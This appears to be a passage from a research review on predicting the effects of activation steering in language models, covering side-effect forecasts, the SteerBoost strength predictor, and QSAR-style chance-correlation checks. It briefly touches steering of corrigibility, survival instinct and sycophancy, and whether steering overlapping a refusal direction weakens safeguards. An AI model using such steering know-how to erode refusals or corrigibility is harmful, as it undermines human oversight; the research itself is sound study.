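Ong and colleagues tested whether cosine similarity predicts side effects. They left out one behaviour at a time, fitted a line from cosine to side effect on the remaining pairs, and used the line to predict side effects involving the omitted behaviour. The ordinary cosine explained 6 per cent of the variance on Gemma-3-4B, 1 per cent on Gemma-3-12B and 19 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B. Whitening, which rescales the vectors to account for how much ordinary activations vary in each direction, raised the Gemma figures to 22 and 23 per cent but did not help on Qwen. No variant explained more than 23 per cent, and a user would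 have to measure side effects to know which variant to choose.

The cosine similarity between two behaviours also depends on the layer, so a user can't look up a single value. *ORBIT* (2026) found that two vectors for tone could be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another. In a smaller experiment on Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues steered each of 26 behaviours at its own layer, and cosine similarity explained none of the held-out variance.

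Two vectors can have similar effects even when their cosine is low. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced sycophancy with vectors for critical roles. These vectors achieved 68 to 98 per cent of the effect of a vector made for sycophancy, although their cosines with it were all below 0.17 in absolute value.

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tried to remove side effects by making the vectors for five personality traits exactly perpendicular. A judge scored each trait from 1 to 5 in answers steered up and answers steered down. On Llama-3-8B, the scores with the original vectors differed by an average of 3.1 points for the intended trait and by just as much for the most affected other trait. With perpendicular vectors, the average difference was still 3.1 for the intended trait and 2.9 for the most affected other trait. On a Mistral model, the largest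 side effects fell from 2.6 to 2.2. The intervention was mild, because the perpendicular Llama vectors kept 83 to 94 per cent of the original signal. But the experiment shows that perpendicular vectors can have large side effects, as in the example with A and B.

Cosine similarity works better in some narrow cases. *PERSONA* (2026) steered a model towards nervousness and found that it also became more careless, as the positive correlation between the two traits would suggest. The side effect was 18 per cent as large as the main effect.

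Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, steered Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time, towards four emotions. Vectors for anger and surprise built from different speakers had a cosine of 0.60, only slightly below the 0.65 between two anger vectors. The sadness vector was much more distinct and worked best. Steering towards anger or surprise mostly produced speech that a classifier rated as happy. This effect was not symmetric. Steering towards anger raised the probability of "happy" from 0.163 to 0.328, while steering towards happiness raised the probability of "angry" only from 0.001 to 0.007.

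Researchers also disagree about whether a steering vector's overlap with a refusal direction signals weakened safeguards.

Ong and colleagues cite *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) as further evidence against vector similarity as a predictor. That study, later retitled *What Can We Actually Steer?*, did not compare steering vectors with each other. Its null result is that the separation of positive and negative examples did not correlate significantly with steering success (rank correlation −0.122).

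Even as evidence about separation, the result is hard to interpret. The paper describes the descriptor once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores. It measures success by the trait score of the steered answers without subtracting the score before steering, so a trait that the model already shows could score well even if the vector had no effect. The study does provide evidence of side effects, since steered answers scored 44 out of 100 for relevance, compared with 79 and 82 for answers from two prompted models.

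### The propagation map

Ong and colleagues' own forecaster uses separate directions for steering and reading, and accounts for the layers in between. It needs between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers, depending on the model, with the judge's scores and the activations at both the steering layer and a layer four or five layers later.

For each behaviour j, they train a linear probe rⱼ to predict the judge's score from the activation at the later layer. They then fit a matrix W that predicts the activation at the later layer from the activation at the earlier one. W is the propagation map. Multiplying it by a steering vector estimates what the push will look like when it arrives, so the forecast is

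effect of i on j ≈ (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

In the example above, W leaves vectors unchanged. If the layers in between instead turned A's vector from (1, 0) into (1, −1), its effect on B would flip sign, from 0.5 to 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

This is close to the first-order argument, with W in place of the Jacobian. But W comes from a regression on ordinary text, so it also captures correlations that aren't causal. If formal answers tend to be long, W may map a push towards formality to a push towards length, even if neither causes the other. W is also the same for every prompt, although Skifstad and colleagues found that Jacobians vary most between prompts in the middle layers, where Ong and colleagues steered.

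Both parts of the idea have precedents. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) fitted the same kind of map between layers on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, and it predicted a model's output from its earlier layers better than the logit lens did. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) fitted a linear map from steering vectors directly to their effects, but learned it from 50,000 measured steering effects, whereas Ong and colleagues' map needs no steered examples.

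### How good are the forecasts?

Ong and colleagues tested forecasts for new steering vectors and for new targets. For a new vector, the forecast ranks the measured behaviours from most raised to most lowered. For a new target, it ranks the steering vectors by their effect on that one behaviour. The table shows the average rank correlation between the forecast and measured effects, first for new vectors and then for new targets. The last row shows the highest correlation that measurement noise allows.

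| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.145 / 0.197 | 0.135 / 0.143 | 0.282 / 0.229 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.244 / 0.275 | 0.274 / 0.320 | 0.248 / 0.208 |
| Probe without the map | 0.288 / 0.223 | 0.338 / 0.290 | 0.248 / 0.240 |
| Propagation map and probe | 0.354 / 0.269 | 0.393 / 0.341 | 0.352 / 0.365 |
| Target's average measured effect | 0.262 / 0.149 | 0.191 / 0.262 | 0.150 / 0.134 |
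| Copying the nearest measured behaviour | 0.466 / 0.323 | 0.518 / 0.395 | 0.523 / 0.516 |
| Ceiling | 0.827 / 0.794 | 0.890 / 0.865 | 0.907 / 0.888 |

The propagation map forecast side effects better than ordinary cosine in all six comparisons, significantly so in five. It was clearly better than whitened cosine in four comparisons and about equal for new targets on the Gemma models. Its correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 are still far below the ceiling. It ranked pairs of behaviours correctly 58 to 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

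These scores also somewhat overstate how well the map forecasts side effects. They cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes recognised reliably in unsteered text, and on all 67 the map's correlations were 0.16 to 0.30. The regression behind W also has a setting that limits large coefficients, which Ong and colleagues tuned on the measured side effects of the other behaviours. With a fixed setting, the correlation for new vectors fell from 0.354 to 0.269 on Gemma-3-4B and from 0.393 to 0.326 on Gemma-3-12B, though it stayed at 0.352 on Qwen. Someone with no steering results should expect the lower figures.

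The paper places more emphasis on forecasting the sign. Among the tenth of forecasts with the largest predicted effects, the sign was right 68, 78 and 71 per cent of the time on the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50 to 58 per cent of the time. But ordinary cosine similarity scored 66, 75 and 67 per cent on its own strongest tenth, and the differences are within the margin of error. The map's clearer advantage is that it needs only a probe for the target behaviour, whereas cosine similarity needs a steering vector for it, and 15 to 20 of the 67 behaviours had none that worked.

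The strongest forecasts also included only about a fifth of the largest tenth of measured side effects, although the predicted sign was correct for at least 90 per cent of those included. A strong forecast is therefore a good reason to check a behaviour, but checking only the behaviours with strong forecasts would miss most of the large side effects.

### What measured effects add

The size of a side effect depends more on which behaviour one measures than on which one steers. The measured behaviour alone explains 34 to 49 per cent of the variance in size, and the steered behaviour alone explains 5 to 15 per cent, so some behaviours change easily whatever one steers. If a user picks the five behaviours with the highest average sensitivity to other vectors, 42 to 54 per cent of the picks are among the largest tenth of effects, compared with 25 to 34 per cent for picks made with the propagation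 map. Average sensitivity is less useful for predicting whether a behaviour will rise or fall, since the same behaviour may rise with one vector and fall with another.

Copying the effects of the most similar behaviour already measured gave the highest correlation in all six comparisons, though its lead over the map was not significant for new targets on the Gemma models. Adding the map's forecast to the copied effects improved the correlation in every comparison, for example from 0.518 to 0.550 for new vectors on Gemma-3-12B.

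Most of the map's remaining error seems to come from the probes. When Ong and colleagues steered the model and gave the probes the real change in activations instead of W's estimate, the correlations were only 0.27 to 0.45. Refitting the probes to the measured effects of other steering vectors raised the correlations for new vectors to between 0.65 and 0.70, so the later layer's activations contain much more information about side effects than the original probes used. Those probes were trained on ordinary text, and steered activations may fall outside the range where they are reliable.

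The map can also rank steering vectors by their total side effects, using only the length of W v. Duan's forecasts of collateral spread among SAE features have a similar aim. The map's rank correlations were 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65, but the more damaging vectors also had narrower strength ranges. When Ong and colleagues controlled for strength, the correlations fell to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first was no longer statistically significant.

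Measuring the side effects of one vector takes 1,920 answers (96 × 20) once its strength range is known. Training the probes and map takes about as many unsteered answers, so the forecaster saves much work only when there are several vectors to compare.

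## How much does a short look at the steered run add?

Looking at a few steered tokens makes it noticeably easier to predict whether the full answer will succeed, especially for concepts the predictor did not see in training. Unlike most static descriptors, these tokens allow a separate forecast for each prompt and steering strength. The main test is SteerBoost, a predictor that Fan and colleagues trained on ASTEER, their collection of judged answers.

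### How SteerBoost works

Steering changes the words a model writes as well as its activations. A comparison between a steered answer and an ordinary one would therefore mix the two effects. SteerBoost separates them in two steps:

1. Generate six tokens with the steering vector applied, and record the activations.
2. Run the unsteered model once over the prompt and the same six tokens, and record the activations again.

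Because the tokens are identical, any difference between the steered activation h′ and the unsteered activation h comes from steering. SteerBoost compares the two at four of the tokens (1, 2, 4 and 6) and at seven layers, from the steered layer to 15 layers later. At each of these 28 positions it computes four geometry features:

- cos(h′, v), how closely the steered activation points along the steering vector
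- |h′ − h|, how far steering has moved the activation
- cos(h′, h), how much of the original direction remains
- cos(h′ − h, v), how closely the change still follows the steering vector

Suppose h is (3, 0), v is (0, 1) and α is 4. At the steered layer, h′ is (3, 4), so the four features are 0.8, 4, 0.6 and 1. If later layers turn the difference between the two runs from (0, 4) into (2, 2), the last feature falls to 0.71.

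SteerBoost also uses the change in the last three features after the first token, the steering strength and the length of v. Its classifier is a series of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. It outputs one of ASTEER's three labels: too little, success or too much.

### How accurate are the predictions?

Fan and colleagues trained SteerBoost on 120 concepts and held out 30. They tested it on new prompts for the known concepts and on the 30 unseen concepts, using the macro-F1 score. The F1 score for one verdict is

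F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For a given verdict, precision is the share of the classifier's predictions that are right, and recall is the share of actual cases that it finds. If a classifier predicts 80 successes, of which 60 are right, and there were 100 successes in all, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over the three verdicts, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones. A classifier that always predicted a verdict covering half the answers would have a macro-F1 of only 0.22.

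For difference-of-means vectors, SteerBoost scored about 0.80 on known concepts in all three models. The paper gives about 0.72 for unseen concepts, although the individual models scored 0.70, 0.69 and 0.72. Probe vectors were harder to predict, with scores of 0.68 to 0.74 on known concepts and 0.65 to 0.69 on unseen ones.

SteerBoost is best at detecting steering that is too strong. It detected 87 to 93 per cent of those cases, compared with 68 to 77 per cent of the cases where steering was too weak. But it misclassified 20 to 37 per cent of the successes as too weak, so a user who relied on it would often reject a strength that works.

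With difference-of-means vectors, the first two tokens accounted for over 75 per cent of feature importance, a measure of how much each feature reduced the classifier's training error. This doesn't show that two tokens are enough, because features at neighbouring tokens overlap, and Fan and colleagues kept all the sampled tokens when they tested the effect of removing groups of features.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) provides independent evidence that the start of an answer matters. Zhu and Zhu steered only one to five tokens, beginning with the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token. In one example, they steered only the last token of a request for drug-making instructions, and the model began its answer with "Sorry" and completed the refusal without further steering. In tests of how a model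 formats its final answer, the effect lasted through the reasoning that came before the answer. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the altered activations or the words already written carry the effect forward.

### What do strength and vector length achieve alone?

The user chooses the strength, and the length of v is a static descriptor, so neither requires a steered run. Fan and colleagues retrained the classifier with only these two inputs and, separately, with only the geometry features. The table shows the macro-F1 scores.

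| Model and vector | Known: all features | Known: strength and length | Unseen: all features | Unseen: strength and length | Unseen: geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, difference of means | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-2-2B, difference of means | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, difference of means | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, probe | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
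| Gemma-2-2B, probe | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, probe | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

The steered tokens raised the score by 0.08 to 0.17 on unseen concepts. They helped less consistently on known concepts, where they added almost nothing for Llama's difference-of-means vectors and slightly lowered the score for its probe vectors.

One likely reason is that vector length can identify a known concept. Each concept has one vector per model and method, so the trees can learn which strengths suit a vector of exactly that length. This works like a lookup table and helps little with a new concept.

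The gain of 0.08 to 0.17 is also relative to a weak static forecast, whose two inputs don't cover the prompt, the separation of the training examples or alignment with the output vocabulary. A classifier with those descriptors might do better without any steered tokens. If so, a short look at the steered run would add less.

The geometry features did better than the full set on unseen concepts in four of the six settings, but they are not independent of strength and length. The layers before the steered one are unsteered and process the same tokens in both runs, so h′ − h at the steered layer is exactly αv, and one of the geometry features is the size of αv.

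Comparing the steered run with an unsteered one seems to matter most for unseen concepts. Fan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers that each read a single activation from the steered run alone. On known concepts, the best of these did about as well as SteerBoost, though finding it required testing every token and layer. On unseen concepts, the classifiers' scores fell by about 0.09 to 0.13, and SteerBoost did better in five of six settings.

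The user can also look at the steered run in the setting where the steering will be used, a possible advantage that these tests don't measure. Pinto found that Gemma-3-12B reached half its maximum effect as an agent at 62 per cent of the strength it needed in chat. A rule about strength learned from chat would miss this shift, but activations from the agent's own run might reveal it. ASTEER contains no agent tasks, so this is untested.

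### Searching for a strength

Fan and colleagues used SteerBoost to search for a steering strength that works on a given prompt. For difference-of-means vectors, they generated six tokens at each of the 45 strengths (270 in total) and ranked the strengths by predicted probability of success. They then generated full answers in that order until the judge model accepted one, trying at most 20. This method reached about 98 per cent of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11 per cent as many tokens.

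The comparison with an exhaustive search overstates the saving, because that search generates all 45 answers even if an early one succeeds. A simpler method tries the strengths from weakest to strongest and stops at the first success, so it finds a working strength whenever there is one. SteerBoost generated about 40 per cent as many tokens as this method, which is still a substantial saving for a small loss in success.

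SteerBoost also beat a rule that reuses the strength that worked best for the same concept on the training prompts. But SteerBoost is allowed up to 20 attempts per prompt, compared with one for that rule.

These figures leave out the work of training SteerBoost. With 120 concepts, 30 training prompts and 45 strengths, SteerBoost is trained on about 162,000 judged answers per model. Building the dataset for one model and one kind of vector took about a day and a half on 15 graphics processors. Trying every strength for a single concept with 100 prompts would take 4,500 answers, so training a new SteerBoost makes sense only for someone with many concepts to steer.

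A simpler check uses the next-token probabilities at a single position. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the steered and unsteered probabilities, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ. The paper treats a divergence of 12 or more as a sign that steering has disrupted the output too much for the target to survive. If the divergence is that high, the method runs the model at one more strength, M, and fits a line:

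KL = aM + b

If a is 0.5 and b is 5, the line reaches 12 at a strength of 14, and the method tries again at 80 per cent of that strength, rounded down to 11. For one pair, Hawaii and Oklahoma, b was 13.69, already above 12, so the method stopped. The lines fitted well for eight of ten pairs, but each was based on only three strengths, and a line fits three points easily. The check also can't distinguish success from steering that is too weak.

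### Judging an answer from the activations

Other methods need the complete answer, so they can replace the judge but not the steered run. Hundia and colleagues proposed that, for well-separated behaviours, the activation at a generated token shows whether steering worked on that example. To test this in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, they generated an answer with steering, then ran the unsteered model over the prompt and that answer. They projected the activation onto the line through the average activations of the positive and negative training examples. If it fell on the positive side of the midpoint, they predicted that the answer showed the behaviour.

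The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how accurate the predictions were, with 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. On multiple-choice questions, the MCC was 0.92 to 1.00 for myopic reward, corrigibility and hallucination in three models, but only −0.07 to 0.30 for survival instinct and sycophancy. The separation index d′ explains this difference, since it peaked at 5 or more for the first three behaviours and at 2.5 or less for the other two.

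The projection comes from the answer letter, so the method checks an answer that already exists. It doesn't require an answer key.

In free text, the predictions were mostly near chance. Almost all the high scores came from cases where every steered answer showed the behaviour. MCC is undefined in those cases, so the study reports accuracy, which can't show that the method recognises failures. High separation did not improve the predictions either. Vectors taken from the end of the prompt had a d′ of 5.2 to 29.3, but their training activations came from before the answer, while the test activations came from the answer itself.

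Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, tried to predict a judge's score from two signals. One is the branching factor, the exponential of the entropy of the next-token probabilities. It is 4 if four tokens are equally likely and 1 if the model is certain. The other measures whether steering moves the output towards the tokens that the steering vector favours:

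KL change = KL(unsteered, vector) − KL(steered, vector)

Here "vector" means the probabilities obtained by applying the output matrix to the steering vector. A positive value means that steering moved the output closer to these probabilities.

Both signals matter because a high branching factor can mean either varied text or noise. Jafari and colleagues picked out two runs that steered Gemma-2-9B towards Christianity and had nearly identical branching factors. The KL signal showed a clear shift towards the vector's tokens in the run that scored 0.22, but not in the one that scored 0.11.

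The full experiment covered nine concepts and 1,152 combinations of model, concept, vector, steering method and strength. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, explained 47 per cent of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's scores and 54 per cent in Gemini's. Each score is a rating of how strongly the text shows the concept multiplied by a rating of how coherent it is.

The paper's experiment doesn't test its conclusion that such signals can predict success before the full text exists, because the signals summarise all 30 generated tokens, the entire answer. The forest also received the steering strength as an input, and Jafari and colleagues do not report how well strength alone predicts the score. They also do not report holding out whole concepts, so the forest may have interpolated between scores at nearby strengths for concepts in its training data.

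### Learning from 50,000 steering vectors

The method closest to a QSAR regression dates from 2024. SAE-Targeted Steering, from *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, fits a linear map from steering vectors to their measured effects:

predicted effects = xM + b

Here x is a steering vector with 2,304 numbers, M is a matrix of fitted coefficients and b is a list of constants. The output is the predicted change in each of 16,384 SAE features. To measure the real changes, the researchers generated short texts with Gemma-2-2B, with and without steering, then passed the texts back through the model and compared the average feature activations.

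They fitted the map to 50,000 decoder directions from a larger SAE, which gave about 22 tested vectors for each coefficient in one feature's equation. For each vector, they chose the strength that raised the model's prediction error by a fixed amount. This keeps vectors from appearing more effective simply because they are more disruptive.

The measurements revealed effects that the features' labels would not suggest. For example, one feature fires on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with it made the model write the digits of years.

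Once fitted, the map can predict the effects of a new vector without steering. The researchers mainly used it in reverse, to design vectors. For a target feature, they took the corresponding column of M, which is the direction with the largest predicted effect on that feature, and subtracted a correction based on b. Across nine topics, the new vectors averaged a best score of 0.360 for expressing the topic coherently, compared with 0.217 for difference-of-means vectors and 0.129 for SAE decoder directions. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, the scores were 0.338, 0.253 and 0.218, in the same order.

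These results are indirect evidence that the map captures real effects. However, the paper doesn't report how accurately the map predicts the effects of vectors left out of the fit, which is the main test by QSAR standards.

The measurements also take far more work than most users could do. The researchers generated 896 texts for each feature of the smaller SAE. At that rate, 50,000 vectors would require about 45 million texts of 32 tokens each.

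### What the forecasts cost

The table compares the work behind each method. The middle column lists the steering results that someone must collect before making the first forecast.

| Source | Work for a new case | Steering results required first | What it predicts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billa | Unsteered passes over the prompts | None | Ranking of concepts by rise in a token's probability | ρ of 0.86 to 0.91 |
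| Khan and colleagues | Calculation from SAE weights | A brief test to filter features | Ranking of features by strength required | ρ of −0.19 to −0.52 |
| Duan | SAE weights and ordinary text | Effects of about 240 other features | Stability and collateral spread | ρ of 0.38 to 0.63 |
| Ong and colleagues | Calculation from the vector, after 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers | None, except for tuning | Ranking of side effects | ρ of 0.27 to 0.39 |
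| Fan and colleagues | Six steered tokens per strength and an unsteered pass | About 162,000 judged answers | Verdict on one answer | Macro-F1 of 0.65 to 0.72 on unseen concepts |
| Jafari and colleagues | A full 30-token answer | About 800 scored combinations | Judge's score | R² of 0.47 and 0.54 |
| *Sweep Less, Steer More* | A full answer and an unsteered pass | None | Whether a multiple-choice answer shows the behaviour | MCC of −0.07 to 1.00 |
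| *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* | Calculation from the vector | Effects of 50,000 vectors | Changes in SAE features | None reported |

We can't rank the methods by the last column, because the scores use different scales and concern different outcomes. Billa's 0.86 is for ordering whole concepts by their effect on one token, at the best layer for each concept. SteerBoost's 0.72 is for predicting the verdict on a single answer at a single strength, and that verdict varies with the prompt. The ablations by Fan and colleagues are more informative, because they compare forecasts with and without steered tokens on the same answers.

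Static and partly observed forecasts can also be used for different steps of the same search. The separation index d′ narrows the choice of layer, and SteerBoost ranks strengths once the user has chosen a layer. Using them together could shorten both steps, but none of these studies tested this.

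## Could the reported correlations be due to chance or confounding?

The strongest correlations are unlikely to be due to chance. Confounding is harder to rule out, because a descriptor and the effect of steering can both depend on the layer, the steering strength, or how probable the target answer was before steering. The main studies controlled for only some of these factors. Chemists faced both problems decades earlier, and some of their tests also apply here.

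### Chance correlations in chemistry

A chemist with enough descriptors to choose from can fit almost any set of measurements. Topliss and Costello warned about this in *Chance correlations in structure-activity studies using multiple regression analysis* (1972). In an example from IUPAC's chemistry glossary entry *chance correlation* (2016), someone starts with 15 compounds and 20 random descriptors, keeps only the statistically significant descriptors, and ends up with about four of them and an average R² of 0.81.

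In *Chance factors in studies of quantitative structure-activity relationships*, Topliss and Edwards (1979) simulated many such studies with random numbers. They found fewer chance correlations than an earlier study had reported, but still a substantial number under some conditions. They stressed that the risk depends on how many descriptors a chemist screened, not just how many ended up in the equation. By that standard, some published structure-activity relationships were less significant than reported.

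The risk of chance correlation also depends on the regression method. *The probability of chance correlation using partial least squares* found far fewer chance correlations with that method than with stepwise regression, which picks descriptors one at a time. With 21 compounds, partial least squares produced a cross-validated r² above 0.25 by chance in less than 5 per cent of trials. The ridge regression that Duan used for SAE features resembles partial least squares in this respect, since it shrinks all the coefficients instead of keeping the best few descriptors.

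### Shuffling the outcomes

Chemists test for chance correlations with y-randomisation. They shuffle the measured activities among the molecules and repeat the whole model-building procedure. After doing this a thousand times, they know how good a fit the procedure can produce by chance.

The procedure has to include the choice of descriptors, as Kubinyi (2004), in *Validation and Predictivity of QSAR Models*, demonstrated on a standard dataset of 31 compounds and 53 descriptors. These allow 317,682 equations with up to four descriptors. The best one has three descriptors and an F value of 23.27. (F compares the variance that an equation explains, per descriptor, with the variance left over.)

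Kubinyi first shuffled the activities but kept the same three descriptors, which is the wrong way to do it. Only 1 per cent of the shuffled datasets gave an F above 9.9. When he repeated the search of all 317,682 equations after each shuffle, the 1 per cent limit rose to 16.0 and the 5 per cent limit was 12.3. The real equation passes both tests, but an equation with an F of 12 would be significant at the 1 per cent level in the first test and not even at the 5 per cent level in the second.

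Kubinyi also replaced the descriptors with random numbers and varied the number of descriptors. The 5 per cent limit rose from 13.0 with 30 random descriptors to 18.1 with 80. By extrapolation, it would take 120 to 150 random descriptors to produce equations that outperform the real one more than 5 per cent of the time.

In *y-Randomization and its variants in QSPR/QSAR* (2007), Rücker, Rücker and Meringer applied such tests to several recently published equations, some of which failed. They point out that readers often can't run the test themselves, because authors don't publish the values of every descriptor they tried. Readers can still run random-number experiments without those values.

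### Correlations without a cause

Passing a shuffling test makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show why the descriptor and the activity are related. Johnson (2008), in *The trouble with QSAR*, illustrated the difference with a graph of US highway deaths against lemon imports from Mexico over five years, which had an R² of 0.97. Johnson argued that chemists had so many descriptors and such flexible methods that wrong models were to be expected, and that they too readily treated correlations as explanations. This was an opinion piece, and the lemon example shows that the mistake is possible but doesn't measure how often chemists made it.

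Dearden, Cronin and Kaiser (2009) were more systematic in *How not to develop a quantitative structure–activity or structure–property relationship*, which lists 21 types of error with published examples, including some from their own work. The errors include using too many descriptors, using descriptors that largely duplicate each other, entering the same compound twice, and leaving out data points without saying so. The examples show that these errors occurred, but the paper did not measure how common they were.

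### What chance could produce in a steering study

Suppose a researcher has measured steerability for 24 concepts, the number that Billa compared on Gemma-2-2B, and tries 50 independent descriptors that are pure noise. With 24 cases, a correlation needs an absolute value of at least 0.515 to reach p = 0.01. Each noise descriptor has a 1 per cent chance of getting that far, so the chance that at least one does is

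1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39 per cent. To keep the overall risk near 5 per cent, the researcher would have to require p = 0.001 for each descriptor, which means a correlation of about 0.63. Real descriptors usually overlap, so 50 of them amount to fewer than 50 independent attempts and the risk is somewhat lower.

Billa's correlation of 0.86 is well above both limits. Even if it had been the best of 50 attempts, a correlation that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100,000 studies.

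How strong the relationship is remains less certain. An approximate 95 per cent interval comes from converting the correlation r to a new scale:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

On this scale, the standard error is about 1/√(n − 3) for n cases. A correlation of 0.86 gives a z of 1.293. With 24 concepts, the standard error is 0.218, so the 95% interval is 1.293 ± 1.96 × 0.218, or 0.866 to 1.721. This corresponds to correlations from 0.70 to 0.94. With only 13 concepts, the interval widens to 0.59 to 0.96. The formula is for Pearson correlations, and intervals for rank correlations are usually a little wider.

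In Billa's results, the correlation of 0.86 on Gemma-2-2B comes from 24 concepts, while the 0.86 on Qwen2.5-7B comes from the 13 that remain after excluding those close to the floor. With the same exclusion, the correlation on Gemma is 0.52 across 12 concepts, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.84. The intervals for the two models overlap too much to tell whether the descriptor works better on Qwen.

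Duan ran far more comparisons but also had far more cases. For each of three models, the study correlated 28 descriptors with 180 outcome measures, making 5,040 pairs. About 50 of these would be significant at p = 0.01 by chance. But with 300 features, the probability that noise would produce any correlation stronger than about 0.25 among the 5,040 pairs is at most 5 per cent. The best single descriptors of stability and collateral spread had absolute correlations of 0.35 to 0.47.

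The best descriptor varied between settings: crowding in GPT-2, the direct-logit footprint for collateral spread in Pythia and Llama, and the length of the encoder direction in Gemma. The best descriptor would also vary if the correlations were noise, but they are too high for that. The dictionaries differ too. For example, of the four SAEs, only Llama's has decoder directions that vary in length, so that length could not predict anything in the other three.

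### Layers and datasets that are not separate cases

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Steering studies often break this assumption by counting each layer of a model as a separate case. A layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar activations and usually similar steering effects. Measuring one concept at 32 layers therefore gives much less information than measuring 32 concepts.

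In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai count each dataset-layer pair as one observation, so their 38 datasets give 1,216 observations across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and steerability on this model is 0.69, with a bootstrap interval of 0.65 to 0.74. An interval that narrow suggests that they resampled individual observations. If only the 38 datasets counted as independent, the interval would be about 0.47 to 0.83.

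The truth probably lies in between. For N observations in groups of m, a rough estimate of the number of independent cases is

N / [1 + (m − 1) × rₓ × rᵧ]

Here rₓ and rᵧ measure how similar the descriptor values and the outcome values, respectively, are within a group, from 0 (no more similar than values from different groups) to 1 (identical). If both were 0.7, the 1,216 observations would be equivalent to 1,216 / (1 + 31 × 0.49), or about 75, independent observations. The correlation would still be clearly above zero, but small differences between descriptors could be due to chance.

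The 38 datasets may not be independent, because they come from only three collections. If a shared question format affects both separation and steerability, adding more datasets from the same collection doesn't remove the confound. However, Bhattarai and Alhanai also report results for each collection separately, and the signal-to-noise ratio predicts steerability in all three.

Different models aren't fully independent tests either if they all receive the same prompts. Billa used nearly the same concept families on five models. Logit-lens accuracy measured on Gemma predicted steering on Llama-3.1-8B about as well as Llama's own accuracy did (0.88 against 0.91). Much of the correlation therefore seems to come from something the models share, perhaps the structure of the concepts or just how naturally the answer words complete the templates.

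*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong et al.) has a similar problem with behaviours. It measured thousands of pairs of them, but behaviours that rise and fall together are partly repeated measurements of the same thing. The side effects followed only about five independent patterns per model, compared with 23 to 26 after shuffling.

### Depth, baseline probability and a shared judge

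A confounder is a third variable that influences both the descriptor and the outcome. If a user only wants a forecast, a confounder does no harm as long as it keeps influencing both in the same way. But the forecast may fail once the user changes the steering strength, the prompts or the layer, and the user could often measure the confounder directly instead of the descriptor.

Depth is the most obvious possible confounder, since logit-lens accuracy and steering effect both tend to rise in later layers. Billa tested for this in three ways. First, he shuffled the steering effects between layers within each concept family 10,000 times, and no shuffle produced a correlation as high as the real one, 0.777. This doesn't rule out depth as the cause, because shuffling removes the steering effect's tendency to rise with depth. Two unrelated quantities that both rose steadily with depth would pass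 the same test. Billa acknowledges that the shuffles don't preserve the similarity between neighbouring layers.

His second test, which removes a straight-line trend with depth, addresses this more directly and leaves a correlation of 0.507. But logit-lens accuracy doesn't follow a straight line; on Gemma-2-2B it stays at zero for most of the layers and then climbs steeply. If steering effects follow a similar curve, the correction removes only part of the shared trend. The reported p-value, below one in a billion, also assumes that the 130 combinations of five families and 26 layers are independent.

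The third test included only combinations of layer and family with logit-lens accuracy above zero. Among these, accuracy still correlated positively with the steering effect, and depth alone did not distinguish effective layers from ineffective ones. This is evidence that depth does not fully explain the correlation, but Billa gives no figures for either result.

A stricter test would swap whole curves between families, for example by pairing the layer-by-layer steering effects for arithmetic with the logit-lens accuracies for geography. Depth would then have the same influence in the real and the shuffled data. With five families there are only 120 arrangements, so the p-value could not fall below 0.008.

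Differences in baseline probability can produce a correlation across concepts between a static property and the steering effect. Suppose steering adds 2 to the target token's logit for every concept. A starting probability of 0.2 rises to 0.65, a gain of 45 percentage points, while a starting probability of 0.001 rises to 0.007, a gain of less than one point. Measured by the gain in probability, the first vector appears about 70 times as effective as the second, although both change the logit by the same amount.

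The same thing affects the logit lens. If a prompt template rarely leads the model to answer "natural" or "artificial", neither word will rank first at any layer, and both will start with a tiny probability. Logit-lens accuracy and the measured effect will then both be near zero, however good the steering vector is. Billa recommends checking the baseline probability for the opposite problem, where the target is already probable and has little room to rise. Measuring the change in logits would largely avoid both problems.

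In the study by Ong and colleagues, the judge is a possible confounder because the same model scored both the unsteered answers used to train the probes and the steered answers used to test the forecasts. If it tends to mistake confident answers for expert ones, the probes could learn this error, and the forecasts would look more accurate than they are. A second judge agreed closely with the first, which makes this less likely unless both share the bias. Similarity between the written definitions of the behaviours doesn't explain the forecasts' accuracy, since it correlated with side effects at only 0.07 to 0.10.

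### Controlling for effect size

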